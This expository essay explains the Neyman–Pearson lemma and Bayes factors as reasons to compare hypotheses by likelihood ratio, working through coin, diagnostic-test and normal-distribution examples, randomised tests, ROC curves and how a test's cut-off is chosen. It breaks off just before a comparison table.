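# The Neyman–Pearson Lemma and Bayes Factors as Reasons for Comparing Hypotheses by Likelihood Ratios

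## Hypotheses, likelihood ratios and the errors of a test

A likelihood ratio compares two statistical hypotheses by dividing the probability of the data if one is true by the probability of the same data if the other is true. If a coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses, for example, that result has probability 0.267 if the coin comes up heads 70 per cent of the time and 0.117 if the coin is fair, so the ratio is about 2.3 in favour of the biased coin.

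Two arguments favour comparing hypotheses by their likelihood ratio. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem of 1933, shows that among tests that reject a true hypothesis at some fixed rate, a test built on the likelihood ratio has the best chance of rejecting the hypothesis when its rival is true. In Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of data, the same ratio is the factor by which the data change the odds between the two hypotheses. This agreement is not obvious, because the lemma concerns how a procedure performs over many uses, while Bayes' theorem concerns opinion after a single set of data.

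### Hypotheses and their likelihoods

A statistical hypothesis is a claim about the probabilities with which data arise. It is simple if it fixes the probability of every possible outcome, and composite if it leaves one or more parameters unspecified. "This coin lands heads with probability 0.5" is simple, while "This coin is biased" is composite because it covers both a coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time and one that never lands tails. The distinction comes from *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933), which contains the lemma. Its standard composite case is a normal population with a specified mean and an unspecified standard deviation.

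In most problems one hypothesis is under test, the null hypothesis or H0, and the other is its rival, the alternative or H1. With H1 on top, the likelihood ratio (LR) is

LR = (probability of the data under H1) / (probability of the data under H0),

so values above 1 favour H1 and values below 1 favour H0. Neyman and Pearson put H0 on top, and in their papers small values count against it.

The English statistician Ronald Fisher introduced this sense of the word "likelihood". In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (1922), he defined the likelihood of a parameter value as a quantity proportional to the probability that the observed data would occur if the parameter had that value. Proportionality is enough because the constant cancels in any ratio of likelihoods. In the coin example, the probability of seven heads contains a factor of 120, the number of orders in which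 seven heads can fall among ten tosses, which cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

Fisher insisted that a likelihood is not a probability of the hypothesis. Likelihoods need not add up to 1 over the possible values of a parameter, and Fisher denied that one could integrate them at all. He argued from the problem of inferring an unknown proportion p from a sample, which Thomas Bayes had studied in the eighteenth century. Bayes had assumed that, before the sample, p was equally likely to lie in any two ranges of equal width. Fisher replied that one might as well describe the same population by an angle θ, with sin θ = 2p − 1, and assume that all equal ranges of θ were equally likely. The two assumptions seem equally reasonable but lead to different probabilities for p after the same sample. The likelihoods are the same on either scale. So one can compute how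 well each value of p predicts the sample without assuming how probable the values were beforehand, but without such an assumption the likelihoods do not yield a probability for p.

Measurements on a continuous scale need one more step, because any exact value has probability zero. Neyman and Pearson (1928), in *On the Use and Interpretation of Certain Test Criteria*, divided the scale into small intervals of equal length h. The probability of a sample of n measurements is then approximately the product of the densities at the observed values times hⁿ. The factor hⁿ is the same under both hypotheses, so it cancels, and the likelihood ratio becomes a ratio of densities. The ratio stays the same if one records the squares of positive measurements instead of the measurements themselves.

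A composite hypothesis such as "the coin is biased" does not give a single probability for seven heads, so it has no likelihood until we either average over the possible biases or choose the one that fits the data best.

### Tests and their two errors

A test is a rule, chosen before seeing the data, that specifies which possible outcomes lead to rejecting H0. These outcomes make up the rejection region. Rejecting H0 when it is true is a type I error, and the probability of doing so is the size of the test, α. Failing to reject H0 when H1 is true is a type II error, which has probability β. The power of the test, 1 − β, is the probability of rejecting H0 when H1 is true.

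*Null Hypothesis Significance Testing I* (Orloff and Bloom, 2022), a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses ten tosses of a coin to test the null hypothesis that the coin is fair. The test rejects on 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 or 10 heads. A fair coin produces one of these counts with probability 0.11, which is the size of the test. The alternative is composite, so the power depends on the coin's true bias. It is 0.18 if the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and 0.38 if it lands heads 70 per cent of the time. A stricter test, which rejects only on 0, 1, 9 or 10 heads, has a size of about 0.02, and its power against the 70 per cent coin is only 0.15. With the number of tosses fixed, shrinking a test's rejection region lowers both its size and its power.

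Failing to reject H0 is a weaker conclusion than accepting it. Five heads in ten tosses do not prove that a coin is fair, since a coin with a 51 per cent chance of heads would give the same result almost as often.

### A diagnostic test and three questions

The American biostatistician Richard Royall used a medical example to show what one can and cannot conclude from a likelihood ratio. A test for a disease is positive with probability 0.95 in a person who has the disease and 0.02 in a person who does not. Let H1 be the hypothesis that a particular patient has the disease and H0 the hypothesis that the patient does not. Both hypotheses are simple. The rule "reject H0 on a positive result" has size 0.02 and power 0.95. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.02 = 47.5 for a positive result and 0.05/0.98, or about 0.05, for a negative result.

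Calculating the probability that the patient is ill also requires the probability of disease before the test, which is convenient to express as odds. The prior odds are the probability of H1 divided by that of H0 before the data, and the posterior odds are the same quotient after the data. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose one person in a thousand has the disease. The prior odds are 1 to 999, the posterior odds are 47.5 to 999, and the probability of disease after a positive result is about 0.045. Counting people gives the same answer. Of 100,000 people, 100 have the disease and 95 of them test positive; of the 99,900 others, 1,998 test positive. So 95 of 2,093 positive results come from people with the disease. Now suppose the patient has symptoms and comes from a group in which one person in five has the disease. The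 prior odds are 1 to 4, the posterior odds are 11.875 to 1, and the probability of disease is about 0.92.

Royall (1997), in *Statistical Evidence*, used this example to separate three questions that a physician might ask on seeing a positive result:

- What should I believe?
- What should I do?
- How should I interpret this result as evidence about disease as against no disease?

Belief depends on the prior odds as well as on the test, which is why the same positive result leaves one patient probably healthy and the other probably ill. A rare condition can remain very improbable even after a positive result. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022) gives the example of Marfan syndrome, a genetic disorder that affects about one person in 15,000. Certain features of the eye occur in 70 per cent of people with the syndrome and 7 per cent of people without it. Finding such a feature multiplies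 the odds of the syndrome by ten, but its probability is still below one in a thousand.

What to do depends on the probability of disease and the consequences of each choice. If the disease is deadly and the treatment cheap and harmless, a probability of 0.045 may be enough to justify treatment. If the treatment is dangerous surgery, a probability of 0.92 may be too low, and the physician may order another test first.

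The likelihood ratio is 47.5 for both patients, regardless of the prior probability or the cost of treatment. Royall held that this number measures the strength of the evidence for disease over no disease. Other statisticians dispute this claim, which is known as the law of likelihood.

These questions should be kept apart because an argument that settles one may leave another open. Bayes' theorem bears directly on belief. Neyman and Pearson said explicitly that their theory concerned action. They doubted that any test based on probability could, by itself, give valuable evidence that a particular hypothesis was true or false, and they looked for rules of behaviour that would seldom mislead in the long run. Even if the likelihood ratio is the right quantity for both belief and action, its observed value may not mean the same thing in both.

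### Two normal distributions

Numerical measurements are less crude than a positive or negative result, and they show how a likelihood ratio grows with the amount of data and the values observed. Suppose x₁, …, xₙ are independent measurements from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, whose mean is 0 under H0 and 1 under H1. Both hypotheses are simple, and Orloff and Bloom use the same pair to illustrate the term "simple hypothesis".

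If the mean is μ, the density of the whole sample is

(2π)^(−n/2) exp(−½ Σ(xᵢ − μ)²).

Divide the density for μ = 1 by the density for μ = 0. The constant in front cancels, which leaves

LR = exp(−½ Σ[(xᵢ − 1)² − xᵢ²]).

Each square bracket equals 1 − 2xᵢ, since the terms in xᵢ² cancel. The exponent is therefore Σxᵢ − n/2. Writing x̄ for the sample mean, so that Σxᵢ = n x̄, gives

LR = exp(n(x̄ − ½)).

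The likelihood ratio depends on the n measurements only through their mean, and it increases with that mean. It is 1 when the sample mean lies halfway between the two hypothesized means. The ratio is the product of one factor per measurement, exp(xᵢ − ½), so a measurement of 1.5 multiplies it by e, about 2.72, and a measurement of −0.5 divides it by e.

Since the ratio increases with x̄, rejecting H0 when the ratio exceeds some cut-off is the same as rejecting H0 when x̄ exceeds some value. For example, rejecting when the ratio is above 1 is the same as rejecting when x̄ is above ½. The sample mean has standard deviation 1/√n, so the size of this test is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds √n/2. By symmetry, β has the same value.

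| n | LR if x̄ = 0.75 | Size of the rule "x̄ above ½" | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 0.309 | 0.691 |
| 4 | 2.72 | 0.159 | 0.841 |
| 9 | 9.49 | 0.067 | 0.933 |
| 16 | 54.6 | 0.023 | 0.977 |

A sample mean of 0.75 strongly favours H1 if it comes from sixteen measurements, but gives almost no evidence if it comes from one.

Size alone does not identify a good test. With nine measurements, one could ignore eight and reject H0 whenever the first exceeds 1.5. This rule has the same size, 0.067, as the rule that uses the mean, but its power is 0.309 instead of 0.933.

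The ratio is also purely comparative. A single measurement of 5 gives a ratio of exp(4.5), about 90, in favour of H1. But 5 is four standard deviations from the mean under H1, so a sensible investigator would suspect that both hypotheses are wrong.

### Where the two arguments came from

Comparing simple hypotheses by their likelihoods is older than either argument. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) traces the practice to Johann Lambert in 1760 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1777, and notes that the philosopher C. S. Peirce called the ratio a measure of "weight of evidence" in 1878.

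Bayesian tests grew out of papers that Dorothy Wrinch and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys published between 1919 and 1923 on how data could give a general law a high probability. Jeffreys (1935), in *Some Tests of Significance, Treated by the Theory of Probability*, turned this idea into a working method. Scientists at the time usually called a difference between two estimates significant if it exceeded what he called a "rather arbitrary multiple of the standard error". Jeffreys wanted a criterion derived from probability theory, so he gave "no difference" and "some difference" a prior probability of one half each, spread the second half over the possible sizes of the difference, and computed the ratio of the two posterior probabilities. Because the prior odds were 1, that ratio was also the factor by which the data had changed the odds, now called the Bayes factor. When both hypotheses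 are simple, the Bayes factor equals the likelihood ratio.

Jerzy Neyman, a mathematician in Warsaw, and Egon Pearson, a statistician at University College London, turned to the likelihood ratio because they were dissatisfied with tests that considered only H0. Their 1928 paper gives an example in which H0 states that a sample of eight comes from a normal population with mean 0 and standard deviation 100, and the eight values all lie between −1.1 and 1.0. A test that rejects only samples far from the centre of the distribution would not reject H0, because these values are so close to it. Anyone looking at them would still reject H0, because a standard deviation near 0.5 fits them far better. The likelihood ratio for a standard deviation of 0.5 against one of 100 is about 8 × 10¹⁵.

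From such cases Neyman and Pearson drew their "principle of likelihood", which was to reject H0 when its likelihood is small enough compared with that of the best-fitting alternative. They also distinguished the two sources of error and fixed the rate of false rejection separately, by computing how often a true H0 would give a likelihood ratio that small. They did not claim that the method was the best available, and they remarked that starting from prior and posterior probabilities led to very nearly the same tests by an almost simpler path.

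Neyman and Pearson used the likelihood criterion before they had justified it. In a 1947 paper quoted in Error Statistics' *Neyman-Pearson Tests* (2024), Pearson recalled that in 1928 they started with the criterion and attached error rates to it afterwards, while from 1933 they started with a fixed chance of false rejection. In their 1933 paper, they conceded that they had proposed the criterion "on intuitive grounds" and had been using a tool they did not fully understand. They replaced the intuition with a problem that has a definite answer: find the rejection region with the greatest power among all those of a given size.

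## The Neyman–Pearson lemma and why it selects the likelihood ratio

Many rejection regions can share one size, as the two rules for nine normal measurements did, so size gives no reason to prefer any of them. Neyman and Pearson argued that if some false rejections are unavoidable, it matters only how often they happen, not which samples cause them. (In a footnote, they allow for other views when the investigator will use the samples that pass the test and discard the rest.) The choice between regions of equal size therefore has to depend on their power.

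### The lemma and its proof

Let p₀(x) and p₁(x) be the probabilities of an outcome x under H0 and H1, or the densities at x if the outcome is continuous. For any region R, let P₀(R) and P₁(R) be the probabilities that the outcome falls in R under H0 and H1. If R is the rejection region of a test, P₀(R) is the test's size and P₁(R) is its power.

For any cut-off c ≥ 0, let R be the set of outcomes x for which p₁(x) > c·p₀(x). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no region of the same or smaller size has greater power than R.

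The condition p₁(x) > c·p₀(x) is equivalent to LR > c, but it also covers outcomes that are impossible under H0, for which the ratio would require division by zero. Including these outcomes in R adds power without adding size, so they always belong there.

To prove the lemma, let S be any other region whose size is no larger than that of R. Any overlap between R and S contributes equally to the size of both regions and to the power of both, so we need only compare R′, the part of R outside S, with S′, the part of S outside R.

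1. R is at least as large in size as S, and removing the overlap takes the same amount from each, so P₀(R′) ≥ P₀(S′).
2. Every outcome in R′ satisfies p₁(x) > c·p₀(x). Adding up over R′ gives P₁(R′) ≥ c·P₀(R′).
3. Every outcome in S′ lies outside R, so it satisfies p₁(x) ≤ c·p₀(x). Adding up over S′ gives P₁(S′) ≤ c·P₀(S′).

Together these give

P₁(R′) ≥ c·P₀(R′) ≥ c·P₀(S′) ≥ P₁(S′).

Putting the overlap back adds the same amount to both ends, so P₁(R) ≥ P₁(S), which is the lemma.

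The proof works because each unit of null probability in R′ comes with more than c units of probability under H1, while each unit in S′ comes with at most c. Replacing S′ with R′ therefore cannot lower the power.

Neyman and Pearson proved the result for a rival test of exactly equal size, with the ratio inverted. They had first found the form of the best region using the calculus of variations. They observed that some small shift in a region's boundary will improve it unless the ratio of the two densities is the same at every point of the boundary. They then used the exchange argument to prove that a region with such a boundary, and with the higher ratios inside it, is the best. The wider statement, which covers every test of equal or smaller size, is now standard, and Kunisky, Wein and Bandeira (2019) give it in *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing*. Fisher refereed the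 1933 paper for the Royal Society and recommended publication, calling it "a considerable advance" in *Referee's report by Ronald Aylmer Fisher* (1932).

When c is above zero, the proof also shows that R is the only best region of its size, apart from outcomes with probability zero. If S has the same power as R, every inequality in the chain must be an equality. Since p₁ is strictly greater than c·p₀ throughout R′, this is possible only if R′ has probability zero, and then S′ does too. *When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?* (2026) gives the general version of the lemma, which has three parts: a best test exists at every size, every likelihood-ratio test is best at its own size, and every best test is a likelihood-ratio test except possibly at outcomes whose ratio equals the cut-off.

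### Five outcomes

Suppose an experiment has five possible outcomes, with these probabilities:

| Outcome | Probability under H0 | Probability under H1 | LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.12 | 4 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.40 | 8 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.9 |
| E | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 |

Only two rejection regions have a size of exactly 0.05. Rejecting H0 on C alone has power 0.40. Rejecting on A or B, the outcomes that are rarest when H0 is true, has power 0.02 + 0.12 = 0.14.

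The proof is easy to follow here because the regions do not overlap. With c = 5, the power from C is 0.40, which is more than 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, and the power from A and B is 0.14, which is less than 0.25.

A is the rarest outcome under H0, but it is just as rare under H1. Rejecting on A uses 0.02 of the permitted size and adds only 0.02 to the power. An outcome's rarity under H0 is a reason to reject H0 only if the outcome is more probable under H1.

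In *The Shadow Price of Power* (2009), the statistician Cosma Shalizi explains the role of the likelihood ratio in economic terms. Adding an outcome to the rejection region has a benefit, its probability under H1, and a cost, its probability under H0. To get the most power from a fixed budget of size, one takes the outcomes with the greatest benefit per unit of cost until the budget runs out. The cut-off is the benefit per unit of cost at the point where one stops, which is why Shalizi calls it the "shadow price" of power.

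This also explains why one should divide the two probabilities instead of subtracting them. Consider an outcome with probability 0.05 under H0 and 0.25 under H1, and five other outcomes, each with probability 0.01 under H0 and 0.10 under H1. The single outcome has the larger difference, 0.20 compared with 0.09 for each of the others. But the five together have the same size, 0.05, and give a power of 0.50, twice that of the single outcome. The difference does not measure how much power an outcome adds per unit of size.

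### A ranking and a place to stop

The lemma uses the likelihood ratio only to order the outcomes. In the example the order is C, B, A, D, E, and a likelihood-ratio test rejects on the outcomes from the top of this list down to some cut-off value of the ratio. The chosen size determines the cut-off, so it does not have to be specified in advance. With a size of 0.05 the test rejects on C, with 0.08 on C and B, and with 0.10 on C, B and A. How to choose the size, or whether to choose the cut-off directly, is a separate problem.

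Any quantity that ranks the outcomes in the same order as the likelihood ratio, such as its logarithm or its square, leads to the same tests. So does scoring the five outcomes 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in descending order of the ratio, starting with C, and rejecting on high scores. The lemma therefore supports ranking data by their likelihood ratio, but the particular value of 8 for C has no special role in it. That value does matter in Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the prior odds by the ratio.

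Kunisky and colleagues show that a different criterion selects the likelihood ratio itself, up to a constant factor. The criterion is to make the average of a score f(x) under H1 as large as possible while the average of its square under H0 is fixed at 1. The average of f under H1 equals the average of LR × f under H0, because multiplying by the ratio turns probabilities under H0 into probabilities under H1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average is largest when f is proportional to LR. Kunisky and colleagues use this result as a heuristic reason to base a test on the ratio, before turning to the lemma. It is a weaker guide to testing than the lemma, since a high average score does not by itself imply low error rates.

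### The lemma applied to normal measurements

The ranking is most useful when there are so many measurements that nobody could list the outcomes. The likelihood ratio shows which summary of the data to use, and that summary is not always the one people would have chosen.

Neyman and Pearson gave an example in which the measurements come from a normal distribution with a known mean, which we can take to be 0, and the question is whether the standard deviation is σ₀ or some larger value σ₁. The ratio of the densities of n measurements is

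LR = (σ₀/σ₁)ⁿ exp(½(1/σ₀² − 1/σ₁²) Σxᵢ²).

Since σ₁ is greater than σ₀, the ratio increases with Σxᵢ², the sum of squared distances from the known mean. The best test rejects H0 when this sum is large. A familiar alternative is the sample variance, which uses distances from the sample mean. Neyman and Pearson thought people had probably often used it even when they knew the true mean.

They compared the two tests for five measurements and a size of 0.01:

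| True standard deviation | Type II error, distances from the known mean | Type II error, sample variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ₀ | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 3σ₀ | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The sample variance does worse because it ignores how far the sample as a whole lies from the known mean. Five measurements clustered tightly around 3σ₀ have a small sample variance, although they would be very surprising if the standard deviation were σ₀. The loss is equivalent to discarding one measurement, because the sample variance of five measurements, suitably scaled, has the same distribution as the sum of squared distances of four measurements from the known mean.

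In the normal example with means 0 and 1, the likelihood ratio increases with the sample mean x̄, so the best test of any size rejects H0 when x̄ is above some value t. A standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 with probability 0.05, and x̄ has standard deviation 1/√n, so a size of 0.05 requires

t = 1.645/√n.

Under H1 the mean of x̄ is 1, so the power is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than √n − 1.645. Substituting the cut-off t for x̄ in the likelihood ratio, exp(n(x̄ − ½)), gives the corresponding cut-off for the ratio.

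| n | Reject H0 if x̄ is above | Equivalent cut-off for the LR | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.822 | 3.63 | 0.639 |
| 10 | 0.520 | 1.22 | 0.935 |
| 30 | 0.300 | 0.0025 | above 0.999 |

With four measurements, no test of size 0.05 can detect a mean of 1 more than 64 per cent of the time. This limit applies to every possible test, so an investigator who wants more power must take more measurements or accept a larger size.

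The cut-off for the ratio falls as n grows, and at n = 30 it is far below 1. This is consistent with the lemma, which guarantees the greatest power for a size of 0.05, whatever cut-off that size requires.

This test was already in common use, and textbooks such as *The Statistical Compass* (2026) call it the one-sided z-test. Neyman and Pearson showed that, given the same information, no other criterion could improve on it. The cutoff 1.645/√n does not depend on the mean under H1, so the same test is best against every mean above 0. Against means below 0, the best test rejects for small x̄.

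### Exact sizes and randomised decisions

When the outcomes are discrete, a likelihood-ratio test can have only certain sizes. In the example of five outcomes, these are 0, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.50 and 1. Suppose we want a size of 0.065. No set of outcomes has exactly that probability under H0. The best region within the limit is still C alone, which has a power of 0.40 and leaves 0.015 of the permitted size unused.

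A randomised test can use the unused size. It rejects H0 whenever C occurs and, if B occurs, rejects when a fair coin lands heads. Its size is 0.05 + ½ × 0.03 = 0.065, and its power is 0.40 + ½ × 0.12 = 0.46. In general, the test rejects when the ratio is above the cut-off, does not reject when it is below, and rejects with a fixed probability when it equals the cut-off. That probability is the unused size divided by the null probability of the outcomes at the cut-off, here 0.015/0.03 = ½.

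At a size of 0.07, a region with exactly the right probability does exist, since A and C together have probability 0.07 under H0. Its power is 0.42. But a randomised test that always rejects on C, and rejects on B with probability 2/3, has the same size and a power of 0.48. Without randomisation, the best region at this size includes A and leaves out B, although B's likelihood ratio is four times as high. This happens because each outcome must be included whole or left out, so an outcome with a higher ratio may not fit within the remaining size when one with a lower ratio does. Randomisation allows a test to include part of an outcome, so following the ranking is always best.

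The gain can be much larger. Dudley (2003), in *Decision Theory and Testing Simple Hypotheses*, gives an example with three outcomes whose probabilities are 0.8, 0.05 and 0.15 under H0 and 0.008, 0.002 and 0.99 under H1. The only non-empty rejection region with a size of at most 0.05 contains just the second outcome. Its power is 0.002, so the test almost never rejects a false H0. Rejecting H0 one time in three when the third outcome occurs also gives a size of 0.05, but the power is 0.33. The example also suggests a simpler remedy, which is to allow a size above 0.05. A size of 0.15 gives a power of 0.99 without randomisation.

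When several outcomes have the same ratio, a test can treat them differently. Habiger and Rudra (2026), in *Minimally Discrete and Minimally Randomized p-Values*, consider five tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.5 under H0 and 0.8 under H1. The ratio increases with the number of heads. Five heads have probability 0.031 under H0, and four or more have probability 0.1875, so a size of 0.1 lies between the two. The usual randomised test always rejects on five heads and rejects on four with probability 0.44. But the five sequences with four heads all have the same ratio, so another test can still reject on five heads, always reject on two of these sequences, never reject on two others, and reject on the fifth with probability 0.2. Both tests have size 0.1 and power 0.508, but the second randomises only 3 per cent of the time under H0, instead of 16 per cent.

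The second test is no less arbitrary than the first. Once we know there were four heads, the tail is equally likely to be in any position under either hypothesis. Its position therefore gives no information about the coin, and the test uses it in place of an outside random number.

Ties can also occur with continuous data. In one of Neyman and Pearson's examples, the hypotheses specify uniform distributions of the same width with different midpoints. For instance, a single measurement might be uniform between 0 and 1 under H0 and between 0.5 and 1.5 under H1. Values above 1 are impossible under H0, so rejecting H0 only for those values gives a test of size 0 and power 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1 the ratio is 1 everywhere. Also rejecting H0 on any part of that interval with length 0.05 gives a test of size 0.05 and power 0.55, and the lemma provides no reason to prefer one part to another.

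Scientists seldom use randomised tests. Dudley points out that an experimenter would not want a conclusion to depend on a random number unrelated to the experiment. *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing* (2024) adds that randomisation makes results harder to replicate and that best tests need it only when the data are discrete, and even then often with low probability. Randomised tests are mainly useful in theory, because they make it possible to state the lemma for every size and give the curve of power against size its simple shape.

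### Power plotted against size

Every test has a size and a power, so we can plot it as a point, with size on the horizontal axis and power on the vertical axis. For the five outcomes, lowering the cut-off step by step gives these points:

| Reject on | Size | Power | Slope from the previous point |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | |
| C | 0.05 | 0.40 | 8 |
| C, B | 0.08 | 0.52 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 0.10 | 0.54 | 1 |
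| C, B, A, D | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| every outcome | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

Adding an outcome to the rejection region moves the point right by p₀ and up by p₁. The slope of this step, p₁/p₀, is the outcome's likelihood ratio. Randomised tests fill in the straight lines between the points. The test of size 0.065 that tosses a coin on B lies halfway along the line between the points for the rejection regions {C} and {C, B}.

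A particle physics paper, *Identifying Phase Space Boundaries with Voronoi Tessellations* (2016), uses this picture to prove the lemma informally. Whatever order we add the outcomes in, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the same five segments. The path is as high as possible everywhere when the steepest segments come first, which means adding the outcomes in decreasing order of likelihood ratio. If we instead start with the outcomes that are rarest under H0, we add A, B and then C, whose segments have slopes of 1, 4 and 8. At size 0.05 this path has a power of only 0.14, and it stays below the best path until size 0.10.

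This plot is called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a name also common in medicine and machine learning. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) notes that the curve for likelihood-ratio tests lies on or above the curve for any other family of tests, and that it is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right. Each equal increase in size therefore adds no more power than the one before. The curve for a worse family of tests may get steeper in places, as the rarest-first path does.

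The slopes also lead to a limit on the power of any test. Tabri (2026), in *A Partial-Matching Proof of the Neyman–Pearson Lemma*, derives this limit from how much of the two distributions can be matched. Multiplying the null probabilities of outcomes A to E by 4 gives 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 1.60 and 2.00. The probabilities under H1 are 0.02, 0.12, 0.40, 0.36 and 0.10. The amount matched at each outcome is the smaller of its two numbers. At B the numbers are equal, so nothing is left unmatched. At C, 0.20 of the probability under H1 is unmatched, and at A, D and E only the multiplied probability under H0 has an unmatched part.

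Now take any test and subtract four times its size from its power. The matched amounts cancel, so only the unmatched ones count, and the result is greatest if we reject wherever probability remains on the side of H1 and do not reject wherever it remains on the side of H0. The most it can be is 0.20. Hence every test satisfies

power ≤ 4 × size + 0.20.

At size 0.065 the limit on power is 0.46, which the coin-tossing test attains, so no test of that size has more power. On the plot, the limit is a straight line of slope 4 that touches the curve along the segment for B and lies above it elsewhere. Other multipliers give other lines, and the best power at any size is the lowest limit given by any of these lines. Tabri does not present this as a new theorem. The argument is appealing because it derives the likelihood-ratio test from the matching, whereas the exchange proof starts with the test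 and then shows that no other test of its size has more power.

With continuous data, the segments merge into a smooth curve. In the normal example, the size is the probability under H0 that x̄ exceeds t, and the power is the same probability under H1. Lowering t by a tiny amount raises the size by that amount times the density of x̄ at t under H0, and raises the power by that amount times the density under H1. The slope is therefore the ratio of the two densities, exp(n(t − ½)), which is the likelihood ratio of a sample whose mean is exactly t. For four measurements and a size of 0.05, the slope is 3.63. Raising the size from 0.05 to 0.06 increases the power from 0.639 to 0.672, slightly less than 0.01 times the slope, because the curve flattens as the size increases.

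Hajek and Kang (2022) show in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Optimal Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves from Likelihood* that the optimal ROC curve determines the distribution of the likelihood ratio under each hypothesis, and that either distribution determines the curve and the other distribution. This is possible because a ratio of r is r times as probable under H1 as under H0. For instance, if a ratio of 8 occurs with probability 0.05 under H0, it occurs with probability 0.40 under H1.

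Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh (2019), in *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, report that the medical literature has long confused the slope of the curve at a point with the slope of the straight line from the origin to that point. In their example, fasting blood sugar is normally distributed, with mean 89.7 mg/dL and standard deviation 5.0 mg/dL in healthy people, and mean 99.7 mg/dL and standard deviation 7.2 mg/dL in people with diabetes. A reading of exactly 98 is 2.68 times as probable in a person with diabetes as in a healthy person, which is the slope of the curve at 98. A reading of 98 or more is about 12 times as probable, which is the slope of the line from the origin and equals power divided by size.

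The same gap appears in the normal example with four measurements. The test is about 12.8 times (0.639/0.05) as likely to reject H0 under H1 as under H0, but a sample whose mean just reaches the rejection region has a likelihood ratio of 3.63.

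## Choosing the cut-off: fixed error rate or weighted errors

The lemma ranks the outcomes but does not determine the cut-off. Allan Birnbaum illustrated this with three best tests of the same two hypotheses. The first has a type I error rate of 0.01 and a type II error rate of 0.05, the second has 0.02 for both, and the third has 0.05 and 0.01. Birnbaum (1977) remarked in *The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory, and as Inference Theory* that investigators always choose one, although nothing in Neyman and Pearson's theory leads to a particular choice.

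Most investigators fix the size, usually at 0.05, however much data they have. They could instead choose the cut-off by deciding how serious one error is compared with the other. Each policy leads to some likelihood-ratio test, so the two are hard to tell apart in a single experiment, but the difference becomes clear when the amount of data varies.

### A fixed size as the data accumulate

In the normal example, the cut-off for the best test of size 0.05 fell from 3.63 with four measurements to 0.0025 with thirty. For n measurements it is

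exp(1.645√n − n/2).

The first term grows with the square root of n and the second with n, so the cut-off tends to zero. With thirty measurements, the best 5 per cent test can reject H0 on data that are 400 times as likely under H0 as under H1. The rejection boundary is x̄ = 0.300, which is 1.6 standard errors from the mean under H0 and 3.8 from the mean under H1.

The 5 per cent test has a power of 0.99994, but to reach its full permitted size it has to reject H0 on some samples that favour H0. The rule "reject when x̄ is above ½" sets the cut-off at a likelihood ratio of 1 and has a size of 0.003 and a power of 0.997. Going from that rule to the 5 per cent test raises the power by 0.003 and the rate of false rejection by 0.047.

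In *Statistics, Likelihood and Evidence* (Rohde, 2004), a coin tossed 30 times lands heads with probability ¼ under H0 and ¾ under H1. The likelihood ratio of H1 to H0 for s heads is 3^(2s − 30). The best test of size 0.05 rejects H0 on 12 or more heads, even though 12 heads are 729 times more likely under H0. Fifteen heads are equally likely under both hypotheses, but by the usual standards they would count heavily against H0, because the probability of 15 or more heads under H0 is only about 0.003.

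A defender of the 5 per cent test can reply that scientists rarely face just two possible means. If the mean could be any positive number, an investigator who saw x̄ = 0.300 would not conclude that the mean is 1. The likelihood of a mean of 0.3 is exp(1.645²/2), or 3.87, times the likelihood of a mean of 0. The reply is fair, but 3.87 is a small ratio, and no other mean can do better against 0 when the result only just reaches the 5 per cent boundary. The reply also changes the problem by making H1 composite. Large samples cause a related conflict in the composite case, which depends on the prior for the unknown mean. For two simple hypotheses, the objection to a fixed size stands.

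### Weighing the two errors

Let a be the weight of a type I error and b the weight of a type II error, both positive. The aim is to find the rejection region R that makes aα + bβ as small as possible. The size α is the sum of p₀(x) over the outcomes in R, and β is 1 minus the sum of p₁(x) over the same outcomes. Therefore

aα + bβ = b + Σ [a·p₀(x) − b·p₁(x)], with the sum taken over the outcomes in R.

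For continuous data an integral replaces the sum. The b in front is the same for every region. Each outcome in R adds its own bracket to the total, whatever else R contains, so the best region includes every outcome whose bracket is negative and leaves out every outcome whose bracket is positive. The bracket is negative when p₁(x)/p₀(x) is greater than a/b. Hence the test that minimises aα + bβ rejects H0 when

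LR > a/b.

Outcomes whose ratio equals a/b can be assigned to either hypothesis without changing the weighted sum of errors. Unlike a test with a fixed size, this one never needs a random number, because it doesn't have to reach a set size.

In the earlier example with five outcomes, equal weights give a cut-off of 1. The best test rejects on C and B, whose ratios are 8 and 4, and α + β is 0.08 + 0.48 = 0.56. Also rejecting on A, whose ratio is 1, leaves the sum at 0.56. If a false rejection is five times as serious as a missed one, the cut-off is 5 and the test rejects on C alone. The weighted sum 5α + β is then 5 × 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.85, compared with 0.88 for rejecting on both C and B.

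*Neyman-Pearson lemma for Bayes factors* (Fowlie, 2021) points out that a region that minimises the weighted sum aα + bβ must also have the greatest power for its size, since a more powerful region of the same size would have a smaller sum. Conversely, a likelihood-ratio test with cut-off c minimises this sum whenever a/b = c, so the cut-off gives the relative weights. Investigators who test at 5 per cent whatever the sample size act as if a false rejection were 3.6 times as serious as a missed effect when they have four measurements, and one four-hundredth as serious when they have thirty. The relative weight changes by a factor of about 1,450 only because the amount of data has changed.

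The next table compares the two policies when the errors are equally serious.

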